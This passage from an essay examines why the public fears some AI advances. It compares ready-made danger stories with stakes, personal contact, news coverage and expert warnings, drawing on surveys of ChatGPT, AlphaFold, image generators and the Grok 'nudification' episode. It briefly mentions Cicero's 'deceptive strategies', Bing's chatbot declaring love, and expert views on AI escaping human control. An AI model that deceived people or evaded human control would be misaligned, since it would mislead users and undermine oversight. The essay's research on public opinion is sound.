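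The weapon story has since spread to biology, AlphaFold's field. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a plan to restrict certain data on infectious diseases, because AI trained on it might help someone design deadly viruses. AlphaFold can therefore fit a danger story too. In 2020 a determined writer could have used real science and a plausible villain to present it as the first step towards designer toxins.

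### Fit in hindsight

That possibility exposes the table's main weakness, which is that whoever fills it in already knows that ChatGPT caused a stir and AlphaFold didn't. If AlphaFold had caused a panic in 2020, a theorist could easily have explained it by saying that a machine had solved a problem that had defeated biologists for fifty years, that nobody could fully explain how it did so, and that this reminded people of *Frankenstein*. If people had received ChatGPT calmly, the same theorist could have pointed out that it was obliging, controlled nothing and apologised constantly, like C-3PO.

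The choice of parts is open to the same complaint. The list counts speech as a separate part, and HAL is the only one of the classic machines that has all five. A list based on the robots of *R.U.R.* might have included "does the work of humans" and "exists in large numbers", and then factory robots would have ranked above any chatbot. Four systems are also far too few, because if exactly one of them caused alarm about a takeover, a random ranking would put it first a quarter of the time.

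A blind procedure would deal with most of this. It could work as follows.

1. Researchers choose the danger story, its parts and the weight of each part, and publish them before collecting any data.
2. AI specialists draw up a list of several dozen major advances and rate how large each one was. The list has to include advances the public never noticed.
3. Writers describe each system in the same format and at the same length, covering what goes in, what comes out and what the system can control. They leave out its name, its maker and anything about its reception.
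4. Raters who don't know the purpose of the study score each description on each part of the story. They also guess which system it is, so that the researchers can set aside the scores of anyone who recognises it.
5. A second team, which hasn't seen the scores, measures how takeover concern changed after each system reached the public. It also records how much news coverage each one received and whose jobs or safety it affected.

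The ready-story view predicts that fit with the rogue-machine story will be related to the change in takeover concern even among advances of similar size and coverage. It would count against this view if the specialists' ratings of size, or the amount of coverage, predicted concern just as well without fit. It would also count against it if fit predicted worry about jobs as strongly as worry about a takeover, because that would suggest the fit scores were measuring fame or general dislike.

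The fourth step is the hardest, since almost any adult would now recognise a description of ChatGPT. Raters could avoid the problem by scoring new systems on the day they are announced, before anyone knows how the public will react. That would take years, and pollsters would have to ask the same question about AI takeover at short intervals, which they rarely do. The second step would also be difficult, because specialists may be more impressed by systems that talk, too.

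### Experiments that describe AI as an agent or as a tool

No 2025 or 2026 study in this literature did the whole procedure, but several tested parts of it. Ladak and colleagues came closest to the blind ratings. They asked 975 American adults about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant and a corporation. Each participant saw 13 of these, each with a picture and a two-sentence description of constant length and structure. They rated from 0 to 100 how far each could plan, control itself, feel pain or pleasure, and do right or wrong.

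Of the AI systems, participants rated Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game *Diplomacy*, highest for planning and self-control, at about 39. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go, was also near the top. Both scored somewhat higher than ChatGPT, and they led the image generator DALL-E by a wider margin. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. If people most feared the systems that seemed best at pursuing goals, they would fear game programs more than chatbots.

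A defender could fairly reply that the questions asked whether a system could work towards goals, not whether the goals were its own. The ratings also differed for moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong. Cicero scored above only AlphaZero and the Roomba vacuum cleaner, while two chatbots, the companion Replika and the mental-health helper Wysa, were among the highest scorers. But a self-driving Tesla came first. People can see how a car could hurt someone without a story about revolt, and Ladak and colleagues suggest that the severity of possible harm may explain the result.

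The study was not blind. Its descriptions named the products, so participants could draw on what they had heard about ChatGPT. The descriptions also differed in content. Cicero's mentioned "deceptive strategies", a phrase that would make most programs sound as if they had plans. The study did not measure fear, and it did not include AlphaFold.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) used an invented assistant, Corion, to avoid famous names. Across four experiments, 2,702 Americans read different accounts of it. In one version, Corion could not turn itself on and did only the calculations people gave it. In another, it switched itself on when a cool breeze entered the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. Other versions described Corion as having feelings or lacking them. The researchers then asked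 participants whether AI in general might be harmful and whether governments should ban certain advanced kinds.

Independence, which is close to "goals of its own", made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that tested it, but the effect was small. In the first it was about half a point on a seven-point scale, and in the largest, with 1,451 people, independence accounted for roughly 0.3% of the variation in answers. It never increased support for bans. Feelings had no consistent effect. They raised perceived harm in one experiment but not in the next two, while support for bans rose in the first, fell in the second and did not change in the third. On this evidence, a single part of the rogue-machine story adds a little concern when everything else is equal, which supports the modest version of the ready-story view. The test was mild, because an assistant that abandons arithmetic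 to read about the weather is much less threatening than a fictional rogue machine, and no version of Corion controlled anything dangerous or turned against anyone.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, groups their beliefs into those that treat AI as a tool and those that treat it as an agent. This grouping can't show that seeing AI as an agent causes concern, because concern is part of how each group is defined. The "tool" group includes the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, and the "agent" group includes the belief that technical researchers should worry about them. The survey also asked about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check. Only 15% of the experts familiar with it agreed that we can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar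 with it. Knowing a technical argument can evidently go along with worry about losing control, whether or not films also influenced the experts.

Describing AI in human terms seems to affect public perceptions less than many critics of AI hype assume. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou and colleagues had some participants read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Another pair of texts, about recommendation systems (programs that suggest what to watch or buy), differed in a similar way. The researchers used a statistic that can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence either way. When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing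 control. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive.

This is weaker evidence against the importance of speech than it first appears. The texts varied how writers described chatbots but not whether chatbots talk, and everyone in the study could already have known that ChatGPT says "I". When Jacobs and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's actual replies, ratings of its mind did rise. A much more direct test would let people use the same system with and without a first-person voice, then measure their concern about takeover.

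Hou and colleagues also had 97 people read openly alarming articles, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, though the result on loss of control was again inconclusive. After reading about the danger, they also described a chatbot in more human terms than they had before. The ready-story view assumes the opposite order, in which people first see a mind in the machine and then remember the danger story.

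## The view that each advance finds its own story: image generators and theft

According to the many-stories view, image generators infuriated illustrators because they fit a familiar story about theft rather than the one about a rogue machine. People know danger stories about thieves and spies too, and each advance in AI reminds them of the one it fits best. The table lists four such stories.

| Danger story | Older version | What people have applied it to | Who does the harm |
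|---|---|---|---|
| The thief | Napster, the 1999 service that let people copy songs without paying | Image generators built from artists' pictures | The company that takes the work |
| The job-taking machine | John Henry, the railway worker of American ballads who races a steam drill and dies | Image generators, chatbots | The employer who buys the machine |
| The forger | Han van Meegeren, the Dutch painter who sold fake Vermeers | AI pictures that pass as human work, deepfakes | The person who passes off the fake |
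| The spy | The telescreens of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | Voice assistants, face recognition | The state or company that watches |

In each of the four, people do the harm and the machine has no wishes of its own, so anyone who looks only for resemblances to HAL will miss all of them.

The theft story fits image generators closely, with companies as the culprit, pictures as the stolen goods and artists as victims whom journalists could interview. The companies built the programs from pictures they had collected from the internet without asking or paying the artists. Users could then get a picture in a living artist's style by typing the artist's name. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) mention in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* that the name of the digital illustrator Greg Rutkowski was among the most popular prompts in the world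 in 2022.

Like the makers of image generators, DeepMind trained AlphaFold on other people's work, in this case protein structures that scientists had determined over decades. But the scientists had put those structures in a public database for others to use, and no accusations of theft followed. This supports the many-stories view, because the theft story fits image generators but not AlphaFold. It also suggests a simpler explanation, that the artists were angry because nobody had asked to use their work.

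### What Americans thought in December 2022

The best early evidence on the wider public comes from Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*. They surveyed 1,035 American adults between 8 and 18 December 2022, about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Stable Diffusion, one of the new image generators, already had more than ten million daily users. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see no tweet or one of four real ones:

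- Suhail Doshi, the founder of an AI image company, called AI art "real art" and described spending an hour and a half adjusting his pictures.
- R. J. Palmer, an artist, wrote that a new generator seemed able to make art that looked entirely human, and that he was "extremely concerned".
- CNN reported that artists were furious to find that AI companies had trained programs on their work.
- The *New York Times* gave both sides of a dispute over an AI picture that had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair.

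Afterwards, 47% of all participants agreed that image generators would steal the styles of human artists, and 51% agreed that they would take artists' jobs; 21% disagreed with each claim. Yet 36% supported developing the generators, 20% opposed it, and the rest were neutral. Half opposed letting AI pictures compete with human art.

Believing that AI art involved theft does not seem to have been enough to turn people against it. Brewer and colleagues combined answers about theft and jobs into one score and answers about supporting AI art into another, and found practically no correlation between the two (r = −0.05). Perhaps many people accepted the accusation but liked the pictures anyway, or felt that it was the artists' problem.

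Compared with seeing no tweet, Doshi's tweet raised support slightly, by 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and Palmer's lowered it by 0.28. The two-sided tweet made no detectable difference. None of the four tweets had a statistically significant effect on beliefs about theft and jobs, though Palmer's came close.

Palmer's tweet, however, was about a machine whose work could pass for a person's, which is closer to the forger or the job-taking machine, and it did not mention theft. CNN's tweet, which was about theft, lowered support by 0.16 points, a difference small enough to be chance, and did not change beliefs about theft or jobs. A defender of the many-stories view could reply that everyone had already read the theft story in the survey. Before answering, all participants, including those who saw no tweet, read that image generators use "data sets of existing images from the internet".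 The tweets also came from different sources and had different pictures, so the experiment can't show which feature of Palmer's tweet mattered.

Brewer and colleagues note that Hollywood had not yet portrayed image generators prominently. That favours the many-stories view, since about half the public held negative beliefs about a technology that no famous film had shown them. But films about other kinds of AI may have had some influence. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more supportive of AI art than people who seldom watched it, but also more likely to expect theft and job losses. Palmer's tweet reduced support more among people who watched more science fiction. These are correlations, and science-fiction fans may simply have stronger opinions about technology, as the study found.

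### Choosing the thief

People who see an AI-generated image as theft could blame the company, the user who typed the request, or the program itself. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) found in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* that whom people blame depends partly on wording. Their interest began with *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that Christie's sold in 2018 for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate. The French collective Obvious had produced it with a program and told reporters that an artificial intelligence had "managed to create art". Obvious seems to have lightly adapted code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old who received none of the money.

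In the main experiment, participants read about how someone made a piece of AI art. Some read that the AI was a tool used by a human artist, and others that it was an artist that acted independently. The picture either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and led to a fine. Participants who read about an independent AI assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. They also assigned a larger share of the prize money and the fines to the technologist and a smaller share to the artist.

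In the experiment, human-like language about AI shifted blame from the user towards the developer, which is roughly what the illustrators of 2022 wanted. Critics of such language often fear that it excuses all the humans involved. The participants were paid online volunteers, and the "independent" version changed both what the AI did and how the text described it, so it is unclear which change mattered.

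Participants also judged how much credit or blame belonged to the people whose work had been used to train the program, and gave them less than the artist, the curator or the technologist. Two years later, people in that position were suing AI companies. Participants in 2020 could have seen them as victims of theft, but the study presented them as contributors. It also described a program like the one behind *Edmond de Belamy*, which learned from long-dead Renaissance masters. The theft story seems to have caught on once living artists could say that their own work had been taken.

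### Fakes, deepfakes and the ban on "nudification"

Public opinion of AI in the arts was still fairly negative in 2025. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 42% of Americans thought AI had harmed creative culture and 32% thought it had helped. For medicine, 43% thought it had helped and 23% thought it had harmed. Artists are more divided than the lawsuits suggest. In a survey described in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025), 61% of artists considered AI models a threat to art workers, but 46% called AI art models a positive development in the field. About 44% thought AI works in their style should belong to them, and 36% disagreed.

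Much of the wider public's dislike looks more like a reaction to forgery than to theft. Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 to imagine seeing a painting they really liked and then learning that AI had made it. Of these, 49% said they would like it less, and 48% said their view would not change. The picture stays the same, as it does when a museum discovers that its Vermeer is a forgery by van Meegeren. People under 30 minded most, with 66% saying they would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those 65 and older. If the reaction came from long familiarity with stories about forgers, we would expect older people to mind more.

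People can also mistake AI pictures for human work when they are trying to tell them apart. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median participant got 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Even among those who most disliked AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, often believing that a human had made it. At least a third of participants in every group, whatever its opinion of AI art, made that mistake. The participants were volunteers who found the test through a blog, and were probably more interested in AI than most people.

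Objections to fake pictures of real people are much stronger. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok drew criticism because users were getting it to "undress" women in photographs, and reportedly some apparent children, by showing them in bikinis or underwear. YouGov found that 87% of Britons thought AI companies should not be allowed to generate such images of adults, and 96% thought the same about images of children. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), the American figures were 80% and 90%.

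A European Union ban on "nudification" took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, according to the wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies must also build in safeguards such as abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

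These polls asked what AI companies should be allowed to do, so they measure support for regulation rather than public concern. Still, they are some evidence against the view that people need a story before they object to a technology. No famous film or novel is about a machine that undresses people in photographs, yet most people could see what was wrong as soon as they heard what Grok's users were doing.

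### When any complaint counts as a story

A defender of the many-stories view might answer that people do know such a story, the one about the peeping Tom. But it is hard to think of a complaint that no story fits. The same American poll found 62% against letting AI give definitive medical diagnoses and 73% against letting it recommend how to vote. A theorist could explain these answers with stories about quack doctors and puppet-masters. Hans Christian Andersen's "The Nightingale", in which the court admires a jewelled mechanical bird and the emperor banishes the real one, fits the illustrators' complaint about lost work very well, but probably few of them were thinking of it.

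If every complaint comes with a story, the claim that concern requires one is empty, and useless for predicting how people will react to the next advance. To avoid this, a danger story should count only if it meets two conditions:

1. The plot was widely known before the technology appeared. It has to be a plot, with someone using a technology in a way that leads to harm, and not just an accusation. A shopkeeper can be angry about a robbery without thinking of any story about robbers.
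2. A substantial share of people bring it up unprompted when researchers ask what the technology makes them think of.

Theft easily meets the first condition. In the first century, the Roman poet Martial complained that a rival was reciting Martial's poems as his own. He called the man a *plagiarius*, or kidnapper, from which we get "plagiarist". Napster was a later case that involved computers, though the victims were record companies.

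The evidence on the second condition is mixed. Brewer and colleagues cite an artist who told NBC News that image generators were committing "forgery" and "art theft". However, reporters choose which quotations to print, and illustrators are a small part of the public. Some Americans do offer "thief" when asked in surveys for their own metaphor for AI. But the 47% who agreed that image generators will steal artists' styles can't count as evidence, because the researchers put the word "steal" in the statement.

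A better test would give two groups the same facts about how companies obtained the pictures, and remind only one group of Napster or a famous plagiarist. If the story adds to people's concern, the reminded group should be more worried than the other. If both groups are equally worried, the facts are enough to explain the concern.

"Nudification" fails the first condition unless any story about voyeurism counts, yet it attracted far more opposition than image generators in general. So the strongest claim, that people won't object to an advance that fits no danger story, seems false when the objections are to particular uses of AI. It could still be true of concern about AI takeover, which these polls did not measure.

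The best example for the many-stories view also has a rival explanation. *ORIBA* (2025), a study of artists who draw original characters, found that they rated image generators lower than chatbots, with averages of 3.07 and 4.07. If resemblance to HAL determined people's attitudes, one would expect chatbots to be rated lower. The theft story seems to explain the result, but it fits both technologies, because AI companies also trained chatbots on writers' work without asking. The more obvious difference is that these artists draw, and some of them were neutral about text generators because they felt that text did not affect their creative passion.

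It is also uncertain whether the thief and the forger are prominent enough in people's minds to compete with HAL. Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction rather than from the real state of the technology. But they were describing the content of films and books, and the public may also have drawn on news about lawsuits.

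### Whether theft leads to takeover

The evidence is thin, but it mostly suggests that believing AI steals pictures does not make people more likely to believe it will seize power. Malecki and colleagues showed American participants a picture and said that either an AI or a human artist had made it, while a control group saw no picture. Participants liked the picture less when they thought it was AI work. But seeing it did not change how much of a mind they thought AI has, or how far they thought it threatened people's jobs or the essence of being human. In earlier experiments by Gabbiadini and colleagues, which the study cites, art and music attributed to AI did increase the sense of a threat to human identity, though that is different from expecting AI to seize power.

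The timing also suggests that image generators did not cause broad public alarm. Pew's measure of concern about AI hardly changed in 2022, when image generators reached a mass audience, and rose sharply only in 2023, after ChatGPT. Many Americans may not have heard of image generators by the end of 2022, so this is weak evidence of how people who had heard of them reacted.

People also ask for different solutions. In *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, 81% of artists wanted companies to disclose in detail which pictures they train on, and the European ban depends on whether the person in the picture consented. Disclosure and consent would do little to stop a hostile AI like Skynet. The politics differ too. An earlier YouGov poll found that 43% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans thought AI companies should not be allowed to train on the open internet, whereas liberals have become much more worried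 than conservatives about AI ending humanity.

The story of machines taking jobs is more likely to lead to concern about an AI takeover. In *R.U.R.* the robots first replace human workers and later kill them, so one play contains both stories. Journalists sometimes mix them as well. Brewer and colleagues quote a warning in a *New York Times* story that "robots are coming for artists", although image generators have no bodies. Most Americans now think AI will reduce the number of jobs (YouGov, 2026). The expected losses had not appeared in the arts by 2024, when the creators most exposed to AI worked slightly more hours than in 2022, according to research reported by Semafor. But people can expect to lose their jobs to machines without believing that the machines want those jobs.

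Concern about present harms and concern about catastrophe also seem able to change separately. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found in three experiments with 10,800 people that participants were much more concerned about AI's immediate risks than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it but, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, no less worried about current harms.

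## The view that people respond to stakes, contact and coverage, not stories

The artists who rated image generators below chatbots may simply have disliked the program that competes with them. Sceptics about stories think most concern about AI likewise has causes other than stories. In their view, people compare a machine to HAL or to a thief to express vividly a worry they already have, so stories describe concern more than they cause it. Sceptics disagree about the cause. They have proposed what people stand to gain or lose, their own experience of using AI, the amount of news about it, and warnings from prominent people.

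### Gains and losses

According to the argument from stakes, people judge each use of AI by roughly weighing how it could help them against how it could harm them. If that is right, asking what people think of "AI" is a bit like asking what they think of chemicals, and their views should vary a lot from one use to another.

The Royal Society (2017), Britain's academy of sciences, had the pollster Ipsos MORI study public opinion of machine learning, in which programs learn from data. According to DataEthics, just under 1,000 people answered a survey and others debated particular uses in four English cities. The clearest finding was that attitudes depended on what the technology was used for. Digital Watch's *UK Royal Society calls for careful stewardship over machine learning* lists the main worries as physical harm (from a self-driving car, for example), replacement at work, services becoming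 less personal, and narrower choices.

Americans were just as selective eight years later. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that majorities wanted AI to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather (74%) and developing new medicines (66%). Only 46% wanted it to help with people's mental health, and 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God.

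If stakes matter, the people with most to lose from a use of AI should worry about it most. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024, found this pattern for police use of face recognition, which concerned 39% of the general public but 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. Some of these systems have made more mistakes with darker skin, and 66% of Black respondents worried about false accusations. There is no obvious reason to think that Black Britons know stories about surveillance, such as Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, better than white Britons do.

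Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, tried to measure directly how people weigh AI's risks and benefits. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years and showed a random 15 to each of 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom worked in Germany. Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall. *AI & Society* published the study as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). The table gives some of the average ratings, on a scale from −100 to +100.

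| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood (experts) | Likelihood (public) | Personal risk (public) | Good or bad overall (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 68 | −66 |
| supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 67 | −51 |
| administers justice in legal matters | −6 | −29 | 65 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 57 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 42 | −43 |
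| carries out medical diagnoses | 79 | 47 | 21 | 16 |
| threatens my professional future | −28 | −18 | 15 | −28 |

Across the 71 statements, the public's ratings of risk and usefulness together accounted for 96% of the variation in overall verdicts, with usefulness counting for more than risk. That seems to leave almost no variation for stories to explain.

But "risky", "useless" and "bad" are nearly the same complaint. Someone who dislikes the idea of an AI judge because of a film would probably rate it as all three, and the statistics would look the same. Brauner and colleagues suspect that people adjust their ratings of risk and benefit to match each other, and describe the answers as emotional reactions rather than careful weighing. The median participant from the public took about ten minutes to complete the survey, which included 75 ratings.

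Some of the results are hard to explain as people weighing the stakes. The German respondents gave a higher personal risk score to AI making decisions about hiring and firing (58) than to AI destroying humanity (42), although the second would presumably harm them more. They may have given extinction a lower score because they thought it unlikely. But the question about how good or bad each development would be told them to assume that it came true, and they still rated the destruction of humanity as no worse than AI supervising their private lives.

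People also seem to worry on behalf of others. AI destroying many jobs got a personal risk score of 49, while AI threatening "my professional future" got 15. So if people respond to stakes, those stakes must include what they expect to happen to everyone else, which they mostly can't observe directly.

In one part of the UK government's survey *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people chose between two possible uses of AI, each with associated risks and benefits. The use itself generally influenced them more than the risks and benefits did, which is another difficulty for the stakes view. They liked AI that detects cancer and disliked AI that marks homework. A defender of the stakes view could fairly reply that people can infer most of what they need to know about the benefit from the word "cancer".

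That reply doesn't work so well for religion, where it is unclear what anyone would lose by having an AI adviser. Dong, Conway and colleagues have a better explanation in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*. They asked 10,000 people how much a good doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist should have traits such as warmth, sincerity, fairness and competence, and how far AI could ever have them. People feared AI in a job more when they saw a wider gap between the traits the job requires and the traits AI could have. This explanation depends on neither personal gain nor the plots of stories, though people's ideas of what a machine can be like may well come partly from fiction.

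### Personal contact

ChatGPT was the first program of its kind that millions of people tried for themselves. A teacher who watched it write a passable essay in ten seconds could see a problem without thinking of HAL. Language models had little press coverage before December 2022. By November 2024, 40% of people in the UK had used one, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. The public had no such experience with AlphaFold, so contact explains the difference in concern about the two systems at least as simply as ChatGPT's ability to talk does.

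This view is much worse at explaining when concern rose. Concern among Americans rose by 14 points between mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the start of August 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Yet only 18% of Americans had ever used ChatGPT in 2023 (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). If the whole rise had come from those users, more than three-quarters of them would have had to change their minds in the same direction. By February 2026, the share who had used it had grown to 44% (though the question had changed slightly), while concern had stayed where it was.

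Contact can also affect people in opposite ways. A quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that nearly everyone who gets health information from chatbots considers it at least somewhat helpful, though they are split on whether they are comfortable sharing personal details. Frequent users of AI tend to be more hopeful about it, but this may be partly because hopeful people are quicker to try it. Americans under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet the youngest adults are the most pessimistic about AI. Of those under 30, 48% expect it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. They may be worried about finding work, in which case their pessimism is a response to stakes.

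People also can't learn some things about AI from using a chatbot. Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI* reports that 59% of people in the UK see AI as a risk to national security, but they would learn little about whether it is one by using ChatGPT for an afternoon. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*, on the same joint research, adds that even people who have had good experiences with AI remain concerned about what it will do to society. Their concern must come from something other than those experiences.

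### The volume of coverage

Allan Mazur, who explained the nuclear polls by the amount of news reporting, first proposed the idea in the early 1980s, and his *Technical Controversies over Public Policy* gives it a chapter as "quantity of coverage theory". The coverage needn't be hostile, because readers of even a balanced article learn that a dispute exists, and many of them take that as a reason to be careful. Mazur's *Growth of Protest* describes how news of a hazard may start with a government agency, a campaign group, a scientific journal or a single prominent scientist who has access to the right journalists.

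The evidence for Mazur's hypothesis is weaker than its reputation suggests. Gutteling (2005), in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, points out that Mazur judged public reaction indirectly, for example by the size of demonstrations or the number of threatening letters. Many writers had since cited the hypothesis, but nobody had published new data on it. Gutteling compared media content on biotechnology with measures of public reaction, and the data did not support the hypothesis.

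The kind of coverage may matter as well as the amount. Nisbet (2006) examined 25 years of articles on genetically modified plants in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* to explain why the subject caused so little controversy in the United States. The proposed factors include which type of journalist covers the subject and how much attention it gets on the opinion pages. Coverage of AI seems to vary in the same way, since AlphaFold was covered mainly by science reporters, while columnists were soon writing about Bing's chatbot.

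The amount and tone of AI coverage are hard to separate. Brauner and colleagues cite an analysis by Fast and Horvitz of three decades of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, which found much more interest after 2009 and more optimism than pessimism. If Mazur is right, this coverage should have made people more worried despite its optimism, but Pew's series starts in 2021, too late to test this. Brauner and colleagues also cite a study of headlines by Sanguinetti and Palomo, which found that coverage became more frequent and more negative after ChatGPT's launch.

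Contact and coverage do not easily explain one result from the Ada Lovelace Institute. Concern in the UK about using AI to decide who qualifies for welfare benefits rose from 44% in the 2022/23 survey to 59% two years later, the most notable increase the institute reports. Yet only 18% of people had heard of this use, so few can have knowingly used such a system or read much about one.

### Warnings from prominent people

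Neri and Cozman studied tweets about AI posted between 2007 and 2018, and noticed that Stephen Hawking's warning spread further than a death in a Tesla. They used the theory of social amplification of risk, in which people and institutions strengthen or weaken a warning before it reaches the public. Linking AI with human extinction became popular on Twitter only after the last quarter of 2014. No AI disaster had happened, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published the book *Superintelligence* that summer, the businessman Elon Musk warned about AI in October, and Hawking's interview followed in December. Neri and Cozman conclude that experts, rather than accidents, had created the public's sense of the risk.

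The timing is a problem for the ready-story view. *The Terminator* turned thirty in October 2014, and people already knew its plot, so the plot can't by itself explain why they started tweeting about extinction that season. However, tweets measure attention rather than concern, and people who tweet about AI aren't typical of the public. The label "expert" also fits Hawking only loosely, since he studied black holes.

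Cues from prominent people could also help explain why liberals have become more worried about AI ending humanity while conservatives have not, because the two groups listen to different people. Such cues also fit the 2023 rise in Pew's figures. Between the two surveys, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. But in the same eight months, people first used ChatGPT, news coverage surged, and Bing's chatbot produced declarations of love. We can't tell from national polls which of these caused the rise.

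### Which worries entered the 2026 elections

Election campaigns provide a different kind of evidence, because candidates have to guess which worries will win votes. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates from both parties in the November 2026 American elections campaigned on job losses, utility bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. All three could affect a voter's household.

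Of these concerns, utility bills are the hardest to explain for anyone who thinks concern requires a danger story, because no famous film is about AI making electricity more expensive. Worries about children don't require a story about killer robots either. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, describes a public anxious about AI depriving children of curiosity and critical thinking, as well as about *Terminator* scenarios.

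Campaigns are a poor guide to how common a fear is, though, because a candidate can promise to make data centres pay for their own power but can't very credibly promise to prevent an AI takeover. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer newsletter, 2026) also judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It reported that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, which could reflect fear of a takeover, worry about children or dislike of technology companies.

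### How a story theorist can answer

Someone who attributes public concern to stories can accept most of this and still argue that stories determine which stakes people notice. The German survey offers some support. On average, the experts thought the 71 developments more likely than the public did. The six developments for which the public's estimates most exceeded the experts' were that AI would destroy humanity, make people lonely, escape human control, have its own consciousness, be omniscient, and consider humans a threat. All of these except loneliness are familiar from science-fiction films. If people were only weighing risks and benefits, it would be odd for them to differ from experts on these points in particular. But they might have picked up the same ideas from Hawking and Musk rather than from fiction.

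The Royal Society's research supports the same conclusion. Rodriguez (2017), in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*, reports that people in Britain were more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. A household robot looks more like something from a film than diagnostic AI does, although a wrong diagnosis can kill. Self-driving cars also look like something from a film, but people can see the danger in them without films.

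Nuclear power offers a parallel. The Los Angeles Times reports that the psychologist Paul Slovic asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. They put nuclear power first, ahead of smoking and guns, while experts put it twentieth. Terry Davies, a specialist in risk management, told the newspaper that any mention of nuclear power evokes "echoes of the bomb". People were certainly thinking about the stakes, but they may have judged the size of those stakes from a story.

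Stories may also determine how much reporters cover an advance. Suppose editors print more about Bing's chatbot than about AlphaFold because a lovesick machine makes a more interesting article, and the extra coverage raises concern. The story would then have caused the concern through the coverage. The blind procedure described earlier would hide this effect because it compares advances that received similar amounts of coverage. Researchers would need to report results both with and without matching advances by coverage.

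The same goes for prominent people, who often use stories to make their point. When Musk warned about AI in October 2014, he compared building it to "summoning the demon" and recalled the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon. It is hard to tell whether his audience responded to him or to the story.

Differences between countries are weaker evidence that stories shape concern about AI. Dong and colleagues cite a survey in which 47% of North Americans worried about harmful AI, compared with 25% of Southeast Asians and 11% of East Asians. They suggest one possible reason is that some national traditions depict AI as kind and others as malicious. But they also mention government policy and people's past experience with intelligent machines, which differ just as much between countries.

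Even the rise in concern about welfare decisions might come from a story, though this is only a guess. In January 2024, between the two British surveys, millions of people watched *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a television drama about faulty accounting software that led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of people who ran local post offices. Its plot closely matches the fear that a computer will make unjust welfare decisions.

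A story that works by directing attention to stakes or attracting reporters is only one contributing cause among several, and people can notice a stake without a story, as they did with electricity bills.

### What each cause predicts

The story explanation and its rivals make the same predictions about ChatGPT and AlphaFold, so comparing those two can't show which explanation is right. Their predictions differ for advances that fit a familiar danger story but lack high stakes, public contact or heavy coverage, and for advances where the reverse is true.

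| Proposed cause | Its prediction | What the story explanation predicts instead |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A silent program that threatens many people's income causes more concern than a talkative one that threatens nobody's | The talkative program causes more concern, at least about a takeover |
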